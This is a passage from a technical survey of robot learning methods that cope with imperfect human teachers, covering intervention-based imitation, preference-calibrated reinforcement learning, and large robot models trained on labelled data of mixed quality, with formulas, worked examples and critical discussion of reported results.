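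Luo and colleagues also had a person teach a real arm, working from camera images, to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse. The robot began with five imperfect demonstrations, and after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%, but the result is still impressive for so little training. These experiments show that a practised operator's timing can be good enough, but not how well the method would work with a novice or someone at the end of a long shift.

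### Learning when the teacher does nothing

HG-DAgger ignores the steps that a teacher leaves alone, and RLIF gives them all the same reward. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to learn more from them by modelling why people step in. Taking over requires effort, so in their model a teacher does it only if the robot seems likely to act considerably worse than the teacher would. The teacher has to predict this, because the robot does not announce its next action. The probability of a takeover in state s is

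E_(a from π_h) [ Φ( E_(a′ from π̂) [ ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) ] − c ) ]

π_h is the teacher's own policy, π̂ is what the teacher expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. E stands for an average, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the peg is slightly off-centre, c is 1, and the teacher would centre the peg 90% of the time and press down 10% of the time. If the teacher thinks the robot is 80% likely to press down, the formula gives a 71% chance of a takeover. If the teacher thinks the robot is only 10% likely to press down, the chance is 20%. So if the teacher doesn't take over, that is evidence that they find the robot's likely action acceptable.

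Neither π_h nor π̂ is known, so MILE trains a network for each. The training objective has one term for reproducing the teacher's actions during takeovers and another for predicting at which steps takeovers happen. The network for π_h then becomes the robot's new policy. Every step without a takeover also helps train this network, which is useful when takeovers are rare.

MILE was the best or joint best method on four simulated tasks after 15 attempts. This comparison favoured it, because the simulated teachers used MILE's formula to decide when to step in. A test with a person and a real arm is more convincing. The arm had to put an octagonal block through a closely fitting hole, and MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. The other imitation methods, including HG-DAgger, barely improved on the initial policy.

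Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the formula on ten people. Each watched three of the robot's attempts, then supervised it and took over whenever they liked. They were in control about 30% to 40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would be right on most steps. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both this rule and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This is rare direct evidence about when real people step in, although it comes from one task with few participants.

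MILE's formula uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that teachers accurately predict what the robot will do. It has no term for inattention, so while a teacher is looking at a phone, MILE treats every step the robot takes as acceptable.

### Stepping in late

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that late takeovers do more harm than good, even though they show the robot how to recover from worse situations. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated teacher of a humanoid robot. The average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones. For example, if a driver takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

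In LfDI (learning from delayed intervention), teachers grade how late they intervened. Grade 1 means that they reacted to a minor error, grade 2 that a crash was about ten steps away, grade 3 that it was imminent, and grade 4 that it had happened or they could no longer prevent it. Teachers can give these grades after all the driving is over.

LfDI assumes that teachers step in when the errors over a recent stretch add up to more than their current tolerance, which the grade represents. If a teacher interrupts one stretch at a tolerance of 3 and leaves another alone at a tolerance of 2, the first stretch must be worse. The two stretches can't be ranked if the teacher interrupts the first at a tolerance of 1 and leaves the second alone at a tolerance of 3, because the second may contain more errors. The clear comparisons become preference labels for training a cost function. The policy then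 learns to imitate the teacher's corrections and to keep the cost low where the teacher made none.

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car in three kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision or a serious error, such as leaving the road.

| Setting | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

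Part of the improvement on the highway came from extra unsupervised drives, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without them, LfDI's rate was 50%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the teachers' own grades with the tolerance they had asked the teachers to aim for, the rate was 58%. So rough grades are still useful, at least in this setting. The difference at the intersection was smaller, about the size of the variation in the results.

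LfDI treats everything the teacher does after taking over as optimal, so it protects against late corrections but not clumsy ones.

### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover also resembles a preference label, since the teacher has chosen one action over another in the same state. Two methods from 2026 combine these preferences with a reward for completing the task, but they respond in opposite ways when the robot's value estimates contradict the teacher's choice.

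Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, published in May, pull the policy towards the teacher's action and away from the rejected one. A learned gate controls how strongly. In states where the teacher took over, training moves the gate towards

σ( Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, robot's current action) )

where Q is the estimated value of an action and σ is the logistic function. The teacher therefore has less influence once the robot seems to have found something better.

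*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) presents PACT, a method for handling attempts that succeed only because a person rescued them. In these attempts, the reward for success also makes the robot's earlier mistakes look valuable. PACT uses a model trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate progress and find the stretch before the takeover where progress dropped. If the robot's estimated value for its own action is higher than for the teacher's, PACT treats the estimates as inflated and lowers the values of the steps in that stretch.

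Suppose the teacher nudges the peg to the left, and the robot estimates a value of 0.5 for the nudge and 0.8 for carrying on. OHP-RL reduces the teacher's weight to 0.43, from the 0.5 it would have if the two values were equal. PACT subtracts up to 0.3 from the values of the robot's suspect steps, which removes the robot's error sooner if the teacher is right but penalises good behaviour if the teacher is wrong. OHP-RL also protects only partly against a mistaken teacher, because the target for the gate never falls below 0.27 if all values lie between 0 and 1.

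Mo and colleagues tested imprecise corrections on a real arm that had to move a sandbag. When the operator guided the arm towards a good path, OHP-RL succeeded 68% of the time and SILRI, a rival that partly imitates the corrections, succeeded 66% of the time. When the operator only moved the arm away from danger, OHP-RL's success fell to 52% and SILRI's to 30%. This supports using corrections as rough guidance, but it isn't clear that the gate was responsible for OHP-RL's smaller drop. On a simpler task, pressing a bell, OHP-RL succeeded every time, but so did a version that trained the gate towards a constant, though that version took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. With ordinary corrections, OHP-RL's clearest advantage was in pushing a ball, where it succeeded 70% of the time and the best rival 46%.

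Liu and colleagues compared PACT on five real tasks with HIL-SERL, an established method that trains on corrections and the robot's own attempts. PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10% to 62.5%.

HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the suspect steps on all five tasks, while PACT underestimated it on all five. On four of them, PACT's error was the larger. Its advantage therefore seems to come from caution about those steps rather than from more accurate values. The comparison did not vary the quality of the corrections, so it provides no evidence about teachers who correct badly. (The next section covers RECAP, which uses corrections to train large robot models.)

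### Which errors each method tolerates

The table combines the test results with what each method assumes.

| Method | Errors it can tolerate | Errors likely to harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from good/bad feedback | Random mistakes in fewer than half the signals | Mistakes that recur in the same states |
| REPaIR | Feedback that is always wrong in some states | Errors in the task reward |
| MIND MELD | Habitual oversteering or late reactions | Lapses, and habits that change with the task |
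| HG-DAgger | Needless takeovers, if the steering is good | Late takeovers and bad steering |
| RLIF | Bad steering and some random errors of timing | Failures the teacher regularly overlooks |
| MILE | Reluctance to take over | Inattention, and waiting to see what happens |
| LfDI | Late takeovers, if the teacher can grade the delay | Bad steering |
| OHP-RL | Imprecise corrections | Errors in the success signal |
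| PACT | Robot mistakes in attempts that a person rescued | Corrections worse than the robot's own action |

A teacher who is reliable on average can still mislead RLIF by making frequent mistakes in one particular situation, as can happen with preference labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people's rates of missed and needless corrections were at most about 11%, well within the requirement of being right more than half the time. But suppose the gripper blocks the teacher's view of the hole, so the teacher steps in on only 10% of attempts that leave the peg half seated, but on 15% of attempts that push it fully home, because the pushing looks rough. RLIF then learns to leave the peg half seated.

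Missed interruptions are more dangerous for RLIF than for a method that only copies corrections, because reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that the teacher doesn't interrupt. An arm that hovers above the board would also avoid interruption unless the teacher objects to the delay. An attacker acting as the teacher could exploit this by deliberately ignoring one kind of failure, but none of these experiments tested that.

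A supervisor's changing standards cause a related problem. The people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog were lenient with it when it was a beginner. A supervisor who is similarly lenient with a robot will let early flaws pass, and RLIF keeps those steps in its data with a reward of 0 even after the supervisor becomes stricter.

A separate check on success reduces these risks. If a sensor or a person confirms at the end of each attempt that the peg is fully seated, the robot gains nothing by hovering or stopping halfway. OHP-RL and PACT include such a check, but it requires someone to define success in advance, and avoiding that requirement is one of RLIF's main advantages.

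## Large robot models trained on data of mixed quality

Discarding flawed recordings is a problem for VLA models because they need so much data. Some developers therefore keep the flawed recordings and label them. The model learns to imitate both good and bad behaviour, with a label in its input that shows which is which, and at run time the label is always set to the one for good behaviour. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained two models this way, π*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026.

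### How RECAP marks each action

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call their method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It begins with a VLA model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trains it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. After that it repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an experienced operator takes over to correct mistakes.
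2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
3. RECAP compares these estimates before and after each recorded action. If the action did clearly better than expected, it gets the mark "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
4. The VLA model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the mark as part of its text input.

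At run time the input always contains the positive mark.

The advantage is the quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed as a model of people's feedback. Each step costs 1, so the value V of a situation is minus the expected number of steps remaining. RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second on these robots, and computes

A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If the estimated time to success falls by exactly 50 steps, A is 0. The researchers usually set the threshold for a positive mark so that about 40% of the robot's new data passes. For folding T-shirts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, only about 10% passed.

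The table applies this to an invented attempt at the peg task, with a threshold of 10.

| What happens in 50 steps | Estimated steps remaining, start to end | A | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot descends towards the slot | 400 to 320 | +30 | Positive |
| Robot drifts and jams the peg | 320 to 420 | −150 | Negative |
| Teacher pulls the arm up, too far to the left | 420 to 410 | −40 | Positive, because it is a correction |
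| Robot moves back above the slot | 410 to 365 | −5 | Negative |

The last row shows that the robot can get a negative mark without making a mistake, in this case for doing something useful a little more slowly than expected.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of asking for the positive mark. If the model has learned the data perfectly, it chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s, positive) = π(a | s) · P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s)

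where π(a | s) is the share of a among the recorded actions. An action that gets the positive mark twice as often as the average action becomes twice as likely. An action that nobody recorded stays at zero, so the robot depends on chance variation and human corrections to discover anything new.

### When a correction is wrong

In the third row of the table, Amin and colleagues depart from the usual rule by marking every human correction positive, whatever the value function estimates, because they found that this helped. They call the choice reasonable if the operators always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), adds that people may not identify the right moment to step in.

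Under this formula, bad corrections can have a large effect. Suppose the data contain 100 actions taken with the peg jammed. The robot took 80 of them, and 8 of those freed the peg neatly and were marked positive. The other 20 are corrections, all clumsy but also marked positive. A policy trained without marks would make the clumsy movement 20% of the time. A policy trained with marks and asked for positive actions would make it 20 times out of 28, or 71% of the time. When the corrections are good, this effect helps, because a few of them can outweigh many failed attempts.

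Further rounds only partly fix this. When the robot repeats the clumsy movement, the value function can mark it negative, but the original corrections stay in the dataset with their positive marks. Occasional random slips do limited harm because most other corrections in similar states will be sound. A habit that the operators share is more dangerous, and an attacker who controlled the takeovers would have every action marked as good.

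Attempts that a person rescued can also distort the value function's estimates, which is the problem PACT was designed to solve. RECAP is partly protected because a rescue usually takes time and the value function counts steps.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The table compares the final policies with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

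| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
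| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

The robots also worked for long periods. Amin and colleagues report that a robot made espresso continuously for 13 hours, and Physical Intelligence describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had not seen before, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Few experiments in earlier sections come close to this. These runs show that the policies can handle liquids, cloth and sticky cardboard for hours, which experiments with a simulated arm pressing a button can't show.

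These results are much weaker evidence about a teacher's mistakes. Nobody measured how often the operators erred, and no experiment varied it. The comparison in the table also changes several things at once. The final model has more data, from situations the robot itself gets into, as well as corrections and updated marks. Any of these could account for much of the gain.

The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections, so practice and marks can be enough. On the same task, Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which gives actions with a higher advantage more weight in training instead of marking them. With the same recordings, this method produced a much slower policy. This is some evidence for marks over weights, but the weighted version started from a model whose earlier training had not included marks.

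A third test could have isolated the role of corrections. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from practice without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. Until the researchers resolve that contradiction, the result shows only that RECAP can remove a specific fault.

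### π0.7 and its notes on each episode

RECAP relies on a network to judge each action, but people supply most of the judgements for π0.7. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes three notes that accompany each training episode, or recorded attempt.

| Note | Where it comes from | What the robot receives at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps | A length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task |
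| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | A person's mark on stretches with an error, such as a missed grasp | No mistake |

The mistake note can mark a fumble without marking the good work around it, while the speed and quality notes describe the whole episode. Notes are sometimes left out during training so that the model can also work without them.

The notes allowed Ai and colleagues to train on failed demonstrations and on attempts by earlier models, including those from RECAP's practice rounds. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), explains that such data would ordinarily risk teaching the model worse behaviour. The single model performed about as well as the separate RECAP policies on espresso, boxes and both kinds of laundry, and had higher throughput on the varied laundry and the boxes.

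Ai and colleagues then trained one version without the notes and another without the robots' own attempts. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, with the largest differences in throughput.

A more careful experiment used only the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. The researchers ranked the human operators' recordings by speed and by how well the clothes were folded. They then trained eight models from scratch, one with notes and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with notes, but could fall when they added them without notes.

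This is the best evidence in this section that labels make flawed human data useful, because the two models in each pair learned from the same recordings. But the experiment trained only one model per condition, on one task, so luck in training could have affected the trend. The flaws were mostly slowness and untidy folds, not wrong actions at critical moments. The experiment also added or removed all three notes together, so it can't separate their effects. Speed may account for much of the benefit, because a clock measures it reliably, whereas a tired rater can give a 4 to an episode that deserves a 2.

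### One model with labels or two separate generators

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, first published in May 2026) reports a case in which labels did not help. It splits the part of the model that produces movements into two generators, one trained only on successful attempts and the other only on failed ones. Both share the network that interprets images and instructions.

The movement takes shape in steps, as in a diffusion policy. At each step, the success generator proposes a change v_s and the failure generator proposes a change v_f. The robot uses

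v_s − λv_f, with λ = α(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two proposals and α sets the overall strength. If both generators propose the same direction, λ is 0 and the failure generator has no influence. If the proposals are at right angles, λ equals α. This matters because a failed attempt often starts well. An arm that will later drop a cube still reaches for it correctly, and the robot shouldn't avoid reaching.

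Zheng and colleagues compared this design with a single generator that received the word "success" or "failure" before the task description. The table gives success rates on five simulated tasks, with 150 attempts per task. The model in the first column was trained without failed attempts, although its data included failures that a motion planner had corrected.

| Task | No failed attempts | One generator with labels | Two generators |
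|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 76.7% | 72.0% | 84.7% |
| Stand a peg upright | 80.0% | 75.3% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 92.0% | 82.5% | 98.0% |
| Put a bowl on a plate and a spoon on the bowl | 45.3% | 45.3% | 56.7% |
| Put a can and a banana on a plate | 56.0% | 54.7% | 71.3% |
| Average | 70.0% | 66.0% | 80.3% |

The two generators scored 11 to 17 points higher on every task. The single generator (first column) did no better with labelled failures than the ordinary model did without them, and on average it did slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues argue that training on failed actions disturbs the part of the network that produces good ones, and that separate generators prevent this.

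This result is compatible with π0.7's, despite the apparent contradiction. The labels here were much cruder. One word covered a whole attempt, so the good opening of a failed attempt counted as failure. RECAP marks each action, and π0.7 adds a note on which stretches contain mistakes. Physical Intelligence also trained on far more data, which may give a model more chance to learn what the labels mean. A small team with a few thousand recordings should probably take the warning seriously.

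The study used the robot's own failures, so it did not test how the method handles a teacher's mistakes. The method could also learn from failed demonstrations, but a good demonstration mislabeled as a failure might then do harm, because the second generator would push the robot away from the right action. Too strong a push (a higher α) does harm even when the labels are correct. Raising α from 1 to 5 reduced success at stacking cubes from 84.7% to 76.0%.

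### When the marks are wrong or ignored

A mark helps only if it is correct and the policy responds to it. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) examined both conditions on two real robots, one stacking bowls and the other hanging a key on a hook. Each task's training data consisted of 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operators deliberately made mistakes and tried again.

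To check the marks, the researchers recorded a separate set of attempts with planned retries and failures. They labelled the 20 or 30 frames after the start of each retry or failure as bad and everything else as good, and applied their own version of RECAP's marking method. On the bowls, it marked 29% of the good frames negative, and 2% of the frames it marked positive were bad. On the key, these figures were 14% and 9%.

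To mark frames, ALIGN instead trains a network to predict whether the second of two frames from one recording comes at least 30 frames after the first. This avoids subtracting one estimated value from another, where small errors in each can produce a wrong mark. ALIGN wrongly rejected 21% of the good frames on the bowls and 11% on the key, with about the same share of bad frames among those it marked positive. But it learns from ordinary demonstrations in which later frames count as progress, so it could misjudge a careful pause.

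Wang and colleagues also changed where the mark enters the network. In RECAP, the mark is text, which must pass through the language part of the model before it can affect the movement. ALIGN feeds the mark directly into every layer of the part that generates actions. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts. χ0 is another system that marks actions by their estimated advantage.

| Training | Bowls | Key |
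|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| With retries, no marks | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| With retries, RECAP-style marks as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| With retries, χ0-style marks as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| With retries, ALIGN's marks as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| With retries, ALIGN's marks in every action layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The full method clearly beat the RECAP-style marks on the bowls, with 27 successes to 15, and fairly convincingly on the key, with 17 to 8. The gains from the individual steps between the two are less certain, and Wang and colleagues say the results don't establish separate benefits from better marks and a better way of feeding them into the network. The comparison also doesn't show how well Physical Intelligence's own system works, since that system learns from much more data and repeated practice. The weakness of text labels might also help explain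 why Zheng and colleagues' single generator, which used a text label too, did so poorly.

These are also rare results on real robots in which the experimenters deliberately included the teacher's mistakes. But every mixed dataset contained the same number of retry recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how performance changes as teachers err more often. Planned mistakes may also be easier to recognise than accidental ones.

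As with teachers, an average error rate can hide where the wrong marks fall. Suppose half the recorded actions at the moment the key meets the hook are misses. If 40% of the misses and 80% of the good actions are marked positive, a third of the actions marked positive at that moment are misses. The marks could still look excellent over the whole recording, because most frames show the arm moving through empty space. A team that relies on such marks should check a sample by hand at the hardest moments of the task.
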